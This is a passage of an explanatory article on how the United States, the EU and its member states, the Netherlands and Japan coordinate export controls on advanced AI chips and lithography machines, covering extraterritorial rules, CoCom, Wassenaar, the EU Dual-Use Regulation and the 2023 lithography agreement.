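# Allied Coordination of Export Controls on Advanced Chips

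## What chip export controls are and why they need allies

An export control is a legal rule that goods, software or technology may not leave a country, or go to a given user, without a government licence. Governments have long used such rules for weapons and for dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. In October 2022 the United States extended them to the chips that train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and to more of the machines that make those chips, with China as the main target. The Netherlands, Japan and other allies later adopted narrower controls. These governments coordinate to try to make their rules match, so that a Chinese buyer refused in one country cannot place the same order in another.

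### The supply chain and the military argument

No country makes an advanced AI chip alone. American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design the leading processors. Factories, especially TSMC's in Taiwan, make them by printing circuit patterns on silicon in layers. South Korean firms make much of the high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough for large AI models. The factories depend on toolmakers in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV (extreme ultraviolet) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. Immersion DUV (deep ultraviolet) machines print the next-finest.

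*Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a survey of allied export law compiled in early 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), also counts Germany among the countries that hold chokepoints, the steps for which buyers have few other suppliers. It cites an estimate by the consultancy Accenture that the inputs to a typical chip could cross borders about 70 times before the finished product arrives.

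The official case for the controls rests on military AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that administers controls on dual-use items, explains it at length at the start of its rule *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Denser chips allow engineers to fit more computing into an autonomous weapon. States also use supercomputers built from large numbers of these chips to design weapons, including nuclear ones. Large AI models can sort through masses of information for commanders, and may lower the skill that an attacker needs to build cyberweapons or biological weapons. BIS controls chipmaking machines for the same reasons, because a country that makes its own advanced chips does not need to import them.

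For years the United States blocked chip sales to the Chinese armed forces but let commercial customers buy freely. CSIS judges that this policy mostly failed, because shell companies passed the chips on to the military. American officials also say that China's policy of Military-Civil Fusion removes the line between commercial and military customers. *Strategic Export Controls and the G7 Coordination Challenge* (Rogowsky, 2026) describes their view that even a commercial AI chip or lithography tool could end up strengthening the People's Liberation Army. The controls of October 2022 therefore applied to China as a whole.

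The military argument has no obvious limit, since almost any advanced chip has some military use. American officials have also gone beyond it. In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, said of America's lead over China in AI and chip design, "No way are we going to let them catch up." An allied government can fully accept the military argument and still see no reason to give up sales to protect an American commercial lead.

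### Four kinds of control

A company that wants to sell an etching machine to a chip factory in Shanghai may need a licence for any of four reasons.

A list-based control requires a licence for machines that meet the technical parameters in an official control list, such as the American Commerce Control List. An end-user control applies to named companies, institutions or people, even if the machine is unlisted. BIS puts these customers on its Entity List, which includes Huawei, the memory maker YMTC and the toolmaker Naura.

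An end-use control depends on what the customer will do with the machine. Such controls traditionally concerned weapons of mass destruction. In October 2022 BIS extended them to the production of advanced chips in China. It defined advanced logic chips as those made with a process of 16 nanometres or below, and has since revised the definition more than once. Under such a control, the same machine might need a licence if it is going to a factory that makes AI processors, but not if it is going to one that makes simple chips for cars.

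Lastly, a services control applies to what people do. An American engineer needs a licence to repair a machine in an advanced Chinese chip factory, even if the machine contains nothing American. Chip factories need constant maintenance, so a control on repair can affect machines that a customer already owns, which a ban on new sales cannot. The control rests on a strained reading of BIS's existing authority over support for weapons of mass destruction. BIS reasoned that help with advanced chips could amount to such support. None of the allied governments that CSIS surveyed reads its own law this way.

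The allies' legal powers were also narrower in other ways. All the allies in the survey apply list-based controls and can generally add items on their own. But the EU and its member states had no end-user controls and had to use sanctions law instead, while Japan's end-user list covered only weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses. As of early 2025, no ally had publicly placed end-user controls on Chinese AI or chip companies, although South Korea and Taiwan restrict some help to the Chinese chip industry under other laws.

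Countries with identical control lists can still get different results, because officials decide whether to grant each licence. American officials have generally reviewed applications to sell controlled chips to China under a presumption of denial, but Japan did not adopt that presumption for its chipmaking machines. A country can also change its licensing policy without changing its list. Rogowsky notes that in August 2025 BIS approved sales to China of Nvidia's H20, an AI chip, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.

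### How American law applies to a foreign machine

An ordinary export control covers goods that leave the territory of the government imposing it, so a company can avoid it by moving production abroad. In 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for exports to South Korea of hydrogen fluoride and other chemicals. According to a World Bank analysis that CSIS cites, Japanese firms responded by making the chemicals at their subsidiaries in South Korea, which was legal.

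The United States addresses this problem through extraterritorial controls, in which a country requires its own licence for goods that foreign companies make and ship abroad. As of August 2026, BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* contains two mechanisms for doing this.

One is the minimum-American-content rule, or *de minimis* rule. A foreign product comes under American law if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value. That share is 25% for most destinations, including China, and 10% for a few embargoed countries such as Iran. A Dutch machine that sells for $50 million and contains $10 million of controlled American parts has an American share of 20%, so under this rule the company can ship it to China without American permission but would need permission to ship it to Iran.

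BIS has set the threshold at zero for some machines. A certain class of immersion lithography machine bound for a factory that makes advanced logic chips comes under American law if it contains any controlled American part. The only exception is when the exporting country has put the machine on its own control list, so an ally can avoid this rule by adopting a similar one. Japan listed the machine in July 2023 and the Netherlands did in September 2024.

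The other mechanism is the foreign direct product rule. Here the value of the American parts is irrelevant, and what counts is the technology somewhere in the machine's ancestry. BIS added a version for chipmaking equipment in December 2024. Imagine a South Korean company that designs and builds a deposition machine, which lays thin films on silicon, for a customer in China. If the machine is of a type that the rule covers, the reasoning goes like this:

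1. An American toolmaker uses controlled American technology to build an etching machine.
2. A factory in Taiwan buys the etching machine and makes ordinary controller chips with it.
3. The South Korean company buys one of those chips and puts it in the deposition machine.
4. The deposition machine now contains a product of equipment that is itself a product of American technology. Because the machine is bound for China, it is subject to American law.

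The South Korean company could hardly avoid this by changing suppliers. A companion rule at first applied to sales to certain companies on the Entity List. In its guidance on that rule, BIS told exporters to presume that any chip, wherever it was made, was made with at least one qualifying American tool. CSIS concludes that effectively every chip now counts as American for this purpose. By August 2026 the companion rule also covered sales to any factory in China that makes advanced logic chips or DRAM, the standard type of working memory.

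Some exports subject to American law do not need an American licence. The rule for chipmaking equipment exempts shipments from listed countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, and from any country with equivalent controls, unless the exporter has a Chinese parent company. South Korea was not on the list in December 2024. As with lithography, BIS offers the exemption in return for countries aligning their controls with American ones.

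The United States needs allies to help enforce its controls because American officials do not staff the customs posts in Busan or Rotterdam. Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* (2026) finds that enforcement of the foreign direct product rule has remained limited without allied coordination. The rule also gives foreign companies a reason to avoid American technology. Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a report for the US Congress, quotes a House committee's 1983 complaint that foreign manufacturers were actively avoiding American products because of the controls. Avoiding American technology would be much harder for a toolmaker today because so many factories use American equipment, though perhaps not impossible over a decade or two.

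### When one country's ban fails

American law states that multilateral controls are the most effective. The reason is backfilling, which happens when one country forbids a sale and another country's firms make it instead. A small example with invented numbers shows how the incentives work.

Chinese factories want 100 machines a year. Toolmaker A in country A and toolmaker B in country B sell them 50 each, and each machine earns its maker's country $10 million. Both governments want China to have fewer machines. A's government values a complete cut-off at $1,500 million a year, and B's government values it at $800 million. Both value a partial cut in proportion. The table shows each country's gain or loss compared with having no controls.

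| | Machines China gets | Country A ($ million) | Country B ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither bans sales | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| A bans, B backfills | 100 | −500 | +500 |
| A bans, B has no spare capacity | 50 | +250 | +400 |
| Both ban sales | 0 | +1,000 | +300 |

Both countries do better with a joint ban than with no controls. But once A has imposed its ban, B gains more by backfilling (+500) than by joining (+300). If B backfills, China still gets all of its machines, and A has lost $500 million by shifting business from its own company to a rival. If A's government foresees this, it will not act alone.

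A can change B's choice with a payment or threat worth more than $200 million. China can also discourage B from joining. If it threatens $400 million of damage to B's other trade, joining leaves B worse off (−100) than if nobody had imposed controls.

A ban by A alone can sometimes work. If B's factory is already at full capacity, A comes out ahead. A still gains slightly if B can replace 16 of the 50 missing machines, but loses if B can replace 17 or more. So a unilateral ban fails when a rival has a comparable product, room to expand and a government willing to license the sales. EUV lithography is the extreme case. ASML has no competitor, so one government can block sales by refusing to license them, but that decision belongs to the Dutch government.

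Earlier controls on computers and machine tools fit the pattern in the table. In July 1978 President Carter denied the American firm Sperry-Univac a licence to sell a computer to the Soviet news agency Tass. The US Office of Technology Assessment (1979), in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, records that the contract eventually went to a French firm, and that Carter reversed the denial in April 1979. In the mid to late 1990s, according to American Machinist's *Wassenaar Failure*, the US government refused nearly half of the licence applications for machine tools bound for China, while European governments approved almost all of theirs. These figures deserve some caution because they come from a trade journal for the industry the refusals hurt.

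The example leaves out at least two things. First, the value of denial can change, because a ban also gives the target a reason to build its own machines, and BIS itself describes Chinese funding for domestic toolmakers. Second, $500 million is a heavier burden for some countries than for others. A survey of studies from 2000, which Casey cites, put the direct cost of American export controls at between 0.007% and 0.2% of national output, which is small for the United States as a whole. The same lost orders matter more to an ally whose technology sector depends on one or two exporters. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues that Washington will have to offset these uneven costs if it wants cooperation to last.

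### From CoCom to the Wassenaar Arrangement

Western governments have partly solved this problem before. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in January 1950 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc and China. It grew from seven members to 17, including most of NATO, Japan and, later, Australia. It had no treaty and no enforcement power. Members kept common lists of embargoed goods, and a government that wanted to let a company sell a listed item needed the other members to approve an exception unanimously, so any member could veto a sale.

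Members rarely used the veto. In 1977 they considered 1,087 requests and rejected 31, and the United States objected in 30 of those 31 cases, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. A government could still go ahead with a vetoed export by invoking its national interest, which happened about a dozen times in 30 years. Some technology also leaked, and American businessmen often cited a sale of French semiconductor technology to Poland as an example.

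American aid held the committee together at first. In 1949 the aid to Western Europe came to almost $6.3 billion, while trade between Western and Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion. From 1951, under the Battle Act, any country that sold embargoed goods to the East risked losing its aid, though Washington never withdrew aid on those grounds. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. Yet in 1979 German, French and Japanese officials still thought CoCom useful, which suggests that a shared view of the Soviet threat also helped hold it together. They complained mostly about American delays, and French officials suspected members of blocking one another's sales until their own industries had caught up.

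CoCom closed in March 1994, when its members decided that an East-West embargo no longer suited the times. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has operated since 1996. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* lists 42 members, including Russia, which has belonged from the start. China is not a member, and neither is Taiwan, where the most important chip factories are. The members agree on common control lists for arms and dual-use items, normally at one plenary meeting a year. The arrangement is "not directed against any state or group of states".

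Each member decides alone whether to grant an export licence. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that no rule prohibits undercutting, so one member may approve a sale that another has just refused.

Unanimity also works differently now. Any CoCom member could block the sale of a listed item, whereas any Wassenaar member can block the listing itself. CSIS estimates that adding an item can take up to three years even with goodwill, and there has been little goodwill since 2022. Just Security states that Russia has vetoed updates to the lists. A European Commission white paper of January 2024 was more cautious, referring to reports that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies, according to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). Wassenaar's deliberations are confidential, so outsiders cannot check the details.

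Any member may, however, control more than the common lists contain. The Netherlands and Japan did so for chipmaking machines in 2023, after an agreement with the United States. A wider group of countries has since adopted matching controls on advanced chips without waiting for Russian consent. Such controls get their legal force from national law or, for members of the European Union, from a mix of national and EU law.

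## Who decides in the European Union: Brussels or national governments

The European Union's 27 member states share a single trade policy, but each keeps its own national security policy. Controls on chip exports restrict trade for the sake of security, so EU law divides responsibility for them between Brussels and national governments. Brussels maintains a common list of controlled items, while national governments decide on licences and may add controls of their own.

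### The split in the treaties

The EU's treaties make trade policy an exclusive power of the Union, so a member state cannot set its own tariffs or sign its own trade agreements. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes trade laws. The European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, adopt them. But the Treaty on European Union makes national security the "sole responsibility" of each member state.

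The first common regime for dual-use items, in December 1994, was split between a regulation under the Union's trade powers and a separate decision under its foreign policy, where governments keep a veto. In 1995 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the *Werner* and *Leifer* cases that a limit on exports is still trade policy even when its purpose is security. The current law, *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), or the Dual-Use Regulation, cites only the trade article of the treaties as its legal basis and applies directly in every member state. Yet its preamble leaves responsibility for individual licences with national authorities.

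### The common list and the licence

The common list, Annex I to the Regulation, contains more than 1,800 items, and an exporter anywhere in the EU needs a licence to send any of them out of the Union. The Commission updates the list, normally once a year, but has little freedom in doing so. Under Article 17, its changes must conform with commitments that member states have accepted in treaties or in export control groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Commission must also consult experts from every member state, and either Parliament or the Council can stop an update by objecting within two months.

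For years, the Commission mostly copied into EU law what Wassenaar and three similar groups had agreed, so the EU list stalled when Wassenaar did. The 2025 update added items that EU governments had endorsed but that the groups could not agree on unanimously, according to the University of Liège (2025).

Under Article 12, an exporter applies for a licence in the country where it is established. National officials then weigh their country's international commitments, any sanctions, its foreign and security policy, and the risk that the goods will end up with someone else. The Commission has no vote and cannot overturn their decision. The main exception is a set of general authorisations in the Regulation itself. The most important one permits exports of most listed items without a case-by-case decision to ten friendly countries, including the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom but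 not South Korea or Taiwan.

A licence from one member state is valid throughout the EU, so the other governments have an interest in it. If the goods are in another member state when the exporter applies, Article 14 gives that state a veto. Any other government that fears for its essential security interests can only ask for a refusal, and the talks that follow are not binding. Under Article 16, the state considering the application must also check whether another member state has refused an essentially identical sale. If one has, it must consult that state, and if it still approves the sale, it must explain its decision to the other governments and the Commission. These rules are stricter than Wassenaar's, but they still allow one member state to approve a sale that another has refused.

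### Items that are not on the common list

New chip technology often falls outside Annex I, at least at first. Three articles of the Regulation allow governments to control it anyway.

Article 4 is an end-use control. An exporter needs a licence if its national authority has told it that the item is or may be meant for any of these uses:

- weapons of mass destruction, or missiles to carry them;
- a military use in a country under an arms embargo;
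- parts for military goods that someone earlier exported illegally from the EU.

An exporter who knows of such a use must report it, and the authority then decides whether to require a licence. A member state may also require a licence if the exporter has grounds to suspect such a use.

Article 4 does little to control AI chips. It has no equivalent of the American control on equipment for making advanced chips. Its military test covers machines for making items on a military list, and a commercial AI processor that an army might later buy is not such an item. Whether the test applies to China at all is also doubtful. Under the Regulation, an embargo counts only if it rests on a formal decision or common position of the Council, a decision of the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe, or a binding United Nations resolution, but the EU's arms embargo on China rests on a political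 declaration by national leaders in June 1989.

Article 9 gives governments much more discretion. A member state may require a licence for any unlisted dual-use item, or prohibit its export, for reasons of public security or human rights. It does not need approval from Brussels, but it must notify the Commission and the other governments without delay and give its precise reasons. The Commission then publishes the measure. The Dutch controls on advanced chipmaking machines are an Article 9 measure.

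Article 10 allows other member states to use such a list but does not automatically apply it to them. Suppose the Netherlands has listed a machine and the Commission has published the Dutch list. A Belgian exporter of the same machine needs a licence only if the Belgian authorities have told it that the machine is or may be intended for a use that raises concerns about public security or human rights. Belgium therefore has to know about the sale and share the Dutch concern before it can require a licence.

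Article 10 was also slow to start. Other governments could not rely on national lists until the Commission first published a compilation of them on 20 October 2023, two years after the Regulation took effect (University of Liège, 2023). The Commission issued a new compilation in July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026).

### One shipment through the system

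Imagine an Austrian company that sells an inspection machine to a chip factory in Wuhan. The machine is in a warehouse in Hamburg and will leave by ship from Antwerp. If it is on the common list, the sale goes like this:

1. The company applies for a licence in Vienna, because it is established in Austria.
2. Vienna consults Berlin, because the machine is in Germany. Berlin has ten working days to object. An objection binds Austria, and silence counts as consent.
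3. Vienna checks earlier refusals and finds that Sweden turned down the same model for the same factory. It consults Stockholm, decides to approve the sale anyway, and sends its reasons to the other governments and the Commission.
4. The machine reaches Antwerp. Belgian customs officers suspect that Vienna lacked important information, so they hold the machine and Belgium consults Austria. If Austria stands by the licence, or does not reply within ten working days (30 in exceptional cases), the officers must let the machine go.

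The Commission's only part in this is to receive notifications.

Now suppose the machine is in the company's own factory in Linz and only Germany has listed it. Austria requires no licence by default. Its officials can demand one under Article 10, but only if they learn about the sale and consider it a security concern. Otherwise the company can export the machine without a licence, while a German competitor needs a licence from Berlin to export the same product.

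Goods normally move freely inside the EU, so the German competitor might consider sending its machine to Austria first. Article 11 allows Germany to require a licence for that transfer if the company or the authorities know that the machine is going on to China without being processed in Austria, and Germany has adopted such a rule. The rule would not cover a real sale to an Austrian dealer who has not yet found a buyer.

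### How far the member states diverge

Governments have used these optional powers very unevenly. The *Information Note* (2026) in the Official Journal of the European Union lists the national measures they have reported to the Commission.

| Optional power | States that use it | Some that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Require a licence for unlisted items if the exporter suspects a dangerous use (Article 4) | 15, and part of Belgium | Germany, France, Netherlands, Poland |
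| Adopt national controls for public security or human rights (Article 9) | 19 | Belgium, Greece, Poland, Portugal |
| Control some transfers to other member states (Article 11) | 13, and part of Belgium | France, Italy, Spain, Austria |
| Control technical help, such as repairs, for unlisted items (Article 8) | 6, and part of Belgium | Germany, France, Austria, Poland |

The figure of 19 overstates how common national controls are. Ten of those states report a law that would let them control extra items, but list none. The other nine have quite different concerns. Latvia lists night-vision weapon sights and powerful air guns. Spain lists explosive-grade ammonium nitrate and equipment for taking over drones. Italy controls small aircraft engines bound for Armenia, Iran, Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan.

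Only a few states have export controls aimed at the chip industry. Besides the Dutch measure, Germany controls certain etching machines, electron microscopes that image chips, and the know-how for gate-all-around transistors, a design that chipmakers use in their most advanced processes. France controls quantum computers and equipment for making and testing advanced electronic components. Lithuania instead prohibits the export of a long list of goods, from integrated circuits and chipmaking machines to ball bearings and trucks, through its road crossings with its non-EU neighbors, Russia and Belarus. The measure probably has more to do with the war in Ukraine than with Chinese AI.

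Additions to the common list can close some of these gaps. Finland reports that the 2025 update replaced all but four entries on its national list.

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), published in June, gives licensing figures for 2024. Member states authorised €77.6 billion of dual-use trade that year, about 3% of all EU exports of goods. They issued 18,549 individual licences and reported 487 refusals. Companies seldom apply for sales that they expect a government to refuse, so the small number of refusals does not prove that officials are lenient. China was the largest destination for individual licences, with €9.6 billion, or 36% of their value.

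The report is less useful for comparing governments. Almost half of the authorised value falls under global licences, which cover many shipments by one exporter, and each member state designs its own. The European Commission gives no precise breakdown of the value of these licences by item or destination. The EU had the equivalent of 415 full-time staff administering the controls, an average of about 15 per member state. Reported violations rose from 192 in 2023 to 270 in 2024, though better detection could explain some of the increase.

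### What changed between 2023 and 2025

The Commission has tried to bring national controls closer together since June 2023, starting with the European Economic Security Strategy. Economic security is the EU's name for policy against risks that arise from trade, investment and technology dependence. The strategy started joint risk assessments of supply chains, critical infrastructure, technology security and economic coercion. *From strategy to doctrine* (2025), published by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, objects that the strategy never clearly defined economic security and used the term as a label for a collection of policy tools. The strategy changed no export control rules, but it made export controls part of an EU-wide policy. Governments had previously treated them mostly as a specialist matter for licensing offices.

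The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) followed in January 2024 with four proposals on how the system should work:

- The EU would add items to the common list when a multilateral group could not decide on them.
- Senior officials from the Commission and the member states would meet in a new forum to coordinate policy.
- Governments would coordinate new national lists before adopting them.
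- The Commission would evaluate the Regulation earlier than the law required.

The white paper did not propose moving licensing to Brussels, but national governments still responded cautiously. In spring 2024 the Council of the European Union invited the Commission to analyse further whether Article 17 could serve as a basis for adding items temporarily. The 2025 list update put much of the first proposal into practice.

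The proposal on national lists led to a Commission recommendation in April 2025. It invites a government to share a draft list with the Commission and the other member states and ask for comments before adopting it (European Commission, 2025). The *Annexe de la recommandation de la Commission* (Council of the European Union, 2025), which foreign ministers approved on 14 April, sets out the procedure. Governments preparing similar lists should try to adopt them at the same time. A government should take any comments into account but may still adopt its list regardless (Council of the European Union, 2025).

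On 3 December 2025 the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief updated the 2023 strategy with what officials had called an economic security "doctrine". According to CSIS's *Unveiling the European Union's Major Economic Security Update*, member states would appoint national economic security advisers, who would meet to identify risks and suggest responses. There would also be a new information hub inside the EU's diplomatic service and a committee of business experts to supply data on supply chains. The doctrine accepts that security can have an economic cost. Parliament later called this a conceptual shift, because the EU had tended to treat open trade as good for everyone involved.

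None of these four documents binds a government, because a strategy, a white paper and a doctrine are statements of policy, and an EU recommendation has no binding force. CSIS calls the doctrine a coordination effort rather than a legal text, and attributes this to the treaties, which reserve national security to the member states. The documents may still have some effect, since a government that has promised to consult others will find it harder to surprise them with a national list. But the changes that exporters must obey have come through updates to the common list, which the Commission has had the power to make since 2021.

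### The case for more central authority

The European Parliament wants to go much further. Its resolution of 16 June, *Role of trade in strengthening the EU's economic security* (2026), describes the current system as "a patchwork of different national policies and measures". Parliament complained that the system depends on slow multilateral groups, adapts poorly to new technologies and works differently in each country. It asked for an urgent revision of the Regulation, with uniform controls across the EU, and for a new economic security unit in the Commission with the authority to enforce export controls. The resolution does not bind the Commission or the governments either.

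Part of the argument is about the single market, because different national rules make backfilling possible between member states. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, also supported the white paper's aim of harmonising controls and called for a more coordinated approach. But an exporter can dislike dealing with 27 authorities without wanting stricter controls, so Bitkom and Parliament may want different reforms.

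Foreign pressure is also an argument for deciding export controls at EU level. Bora and Rueda (2025), in a policy brief from a research centre at the Free University of Brussels, trace the calls for a unified policy to cases such as the American measures that affected ASML. The United States dealt with the Dutch government in that case, and CSIS notes that this confused the Commission's efforts to build a more uniform approach. A government that makes its own decision also has to face any retaliation by itself. If the EU decided instead, a country applying pressure would have to reckon with a market of 450 million consumers. The European Parliament also suggested that the EU share the costs when a member state suffers for its response to coercion.

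Central decisions would still leave individual states under pressure. When the EU was deciding on extra duties on Chinese electric cars, China threatened to limit imports of Spanish pork and French cognac to sway those countries' governments. The EU adopted the duties anyway, but Bruegel warns that such threats might work better where the EU can act only if a qualified majority of governments votes in favour. A joint decision on chip exports could easily require such a majority. China could then block it by winning over enough countries that sell it pork, cars or wine and have no chip industry to protect, without having to persuade the one country that makes the machine.

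### The case against

Bora and Rueda name resistance from the larger member states as a major obstacle. Member governments have so far agreed to consult one another while keeping the right to decide.

Their legal argument rests on the treaty rule on national security. It is strong against letting a Commission office grant or refuse licences, because a licence for a sensitive machine may depend on an assessment of a foreign army, which is close to the core of what the treaties reserve to the member states. It is much weaker against a common list that the EU could change without waiting for Wassenaar, because the EU already adopts a binding list under its trade powers. A revised Regulation could also make national lists apply across the EU automatically, or give more governments the kind of veto that Germany had over the hypothetical shipment from Hamburg, and national officials would still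 decide on licences.

Intelligence is a more practical difficulty. It takes intelligence services to establish whether a buyer in Wuhan is a front for the Chinese armed forces, and those services belong to the member states. They may tell their own licensing office things that they would not tell 26 other governments. The Regulation lets a government that imposes a control under Article 4 withhold the details if it considers them too sensitive. Parliament's proposed unit would rely on national intelligence services for support. Unless they shared much more than they do now, the unit could decide with less information than the Dutch or German authorities already have.

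Defenders of national control can also point to accountability. A minister who refuses a licence answers to a national parliament, and the lost orders and any retaliation fall mainly on that country. If the Commission refused a licence for an ASML machine, most of the cost would still fall on the Netherlands, but Dutch voters could not remove the people who made the decision. Supporters of centralisation can reply that the European Parliament can dismiss the Commission, and that sharing the costs would make the arrangement fairer. Nobody has yet promised the money for cost-sharing, which Parliament has so far only asked the Commission to explore.

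The case for a common list that the EU can update by itself looks considerably stronger than the case for licensing in Brussels. A common list would remove most of the differences between companies in the single market without requiring anyone to hand over intelligence on particular buyers. It would do less about foreign pressure, because a single national government would still issue the licence for each machine.

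### The evaluation that began in 2026

The Commission is now evaluating the whole Regulation. The white paper had proposed starting an early evaluation in the first quarter of 2025, but the Commission launched it on 25 June 2026, less than three months before the start of the period in which Article 26 required one. According to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026), the evaluation should identify shortcomings in the current regime and draw lessons for making it more effective.

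A public consultation ran from 23 July to 15 October 2026, according to the European Commission's *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence*. MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026) reports that the Commission said changes may be necessary to address new security threats while reducing the burden on businesses. These two aims could conflict, because a longer control list means more licence applications.

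The Commission has until September 2028 to report its findings. Any change to the Regulation would then need a proposal from the Commission, the agreement of Parliament and the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The population requirement gives the larger states a lot of weight. The previous revision took almost five years, from the Commission's proposal in September 2016 to adoption in May 2021. Until the Regulation is revised again, a government that wants to control a machine before it is on the common list will have to act under Article 9, as the Dutch government did with lithography machines.

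## The lithography agreement between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan

In 2019, four years before it used Article 9, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV lithography machine to a Chinese customer. It did so at the last minute and under heavy American pressure, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

The Dutch government needed no new powers to block exports of EUV machines to China. The Wassenaar list already included lithography machines that use light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, and EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. ASML therefore needed a licence, and the Dutch stopped granting EUV licences for China, as CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* explains. Immersion DUV machines use light of exactly 193 nanometres, so the list did not cover them.

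Chinese chipmakers bought immersion machines instead. A factory can expose the same wafer several times to print finer patterns than these machines normally allow. This costs more and yields fewer working chips, but Chinese engineers have made advanced chips this way. Most of the later negotiations were about immersion machines.

### The American rules of October 2022

The United States consulted its main allies but imposed its own controls on 7 October 2022 without waiting for them to act. BIS listed 11 kinds of chipmaking machine that only advanced factories need and required a licence for any sale of one to China. An end-use control required a licence for other chipmaking equipment only if it was going to a factory that made advanced chips. These were logic chips at 16 nanometres or below, DRAM at 18 nanometres or below and NAND storage chips with at least 128 layers.

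CSIS gives the example of SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips. Some of its factories made 14-nanometre chips in 2022, and BIS would presumptively refuse a licence for any equipment going to them. SMIC's 28-nanometre factories could still buy general-purpose equipment, but none of the 11 listed machines. BIS was more lenient towards foreign-owned factories in China, reviewing their applications case by case, and it soon gave South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers one-year authorisations.

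The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) also controlled American help with advanced chip production, starting on 12 October, five days after the announcement.

According to CSIS, Washington moved before its allies because Chinese companies were buying equipment as fast as they could, and because it wanted to show that it would not ask allies to bear costs it refused to bear itself. Moving first was risky. American firms were the only or dominant suppliers of several kinds of tool, and Dutch and Japanese companies had not thought it worth spending billions to compete with them. The ban could have changed their minds, because a newcomer would have had the Chinese market to itself. CSIS estimated that China would probably need decades to replace the American machines on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

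### The agreement of January 2023

In late January 2023 the three governments reached an agreement that none of them published. Some officials preferred to call it an "understanding", since they had not settled all the details. CSIS thinks the governments kept quiet to reduce China's desire to retaliate. Their worry was reasonable, because China's ambassador to the Netherlands had warned in an interview that his country "won't just swallow this", according to CSIS's survey of allied law.

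According to CSIS's sources, the Netherlands and Japan made at least two promises in the agreement. They would stop their companies from taking over the sales that American firms had given up, and they would restrict their own exports of advanced lithography machines. The second promise was a larger concession, because their companies together held over 99% of the world market for the main lithography machines in 2019 and American firms had almost no comparable sales to give up.

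The governments did not reveal which lithography machines the agreement covered. CSIS inferred that the threshold was immersion DUV, and the Dutch rules later confirmed this. But CSIS was wrong about the legal basis. It read BIS's arguments about nuclear weapons partly as a hint to the Dutch that they could use Article 4 of the EU Regulation. The Dutch instead used Article 9, which did not require them to link the machines to a weapons programme.

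### Japan's list and the Dutch licence rule

Japan and the Netherlands announced their plans for export controls in March 2023. Japan's controls on 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment took effect in July, under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949. The Dutch trade minister signed an order in June that took effect on 1 September. The order did not require new legislation from the Dutch parliament, although ASML had expected it would.

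Neither the Dutch nor the Japanese government singled out China. The Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) calls the Dutch measure "country-neutral". The order, the Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), requires a licence for every destination outside the EU, including Taiwan and the United States. It mentions advanced weapons and the Netherlands' exceptional place in the supply chain, and adds that uncontrolled exports could have other significant long-term effects on Dutch and allied security, without explaining what these are.

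This neutrality is mostly formal. Van Gerven wrote in *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well* that everyone expected the government to refuse applications for Chinese customers. The Dutch trade magazine Computable likewise described the controls as aimed in practice at exports to China. The neutrality still has some value, because the Dutch could tell Beijing that they had applied the same rule to everyone, and they could approve a Chinese sale without changing the law.

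The order had to catch immersion machines while leaving out the simpler DUV machines that make ordinary chips. It does this partly with a formula for resolution, the smallest feature that a machine can print:

resolution = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. An immersion machine has water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to about 1.35, compared with about 0.93 for a good dry machine. With 193-nanometre light, the Dutch order's formula gives a resolution of about 36 nanometres for the immersion machine and about 52 for the dry one. The order covers machines with a resolution of 45 nanometres or less. The Dutch brought immersion machines under control largely by changing a constant in Wassenaar's formula from 0.35 to 0.25. With 0.35, the same immersion machine has a resolution of 50 nanometres,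 which leaves it off Wassenaar's list.

The order also sets a limit for overlay, the accuracy with which a machine lines up a new pattern with one already printed. Overlay is especially important when a factory exposes the same layer several times. The 2023 order covered immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less, which ASML confirmed were its NXT:2000i and later models. The order also covered some deposition equipment, which affected a second Dutch company, ASM. The government expected 24 licence applications at first and about 20 a year afterwards.

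The delay between announcement and enforcement weakened the controls by giving China time to import more equipment. According to a Financial Times analysis that CSIS cites, China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan.

### The older immersion machines

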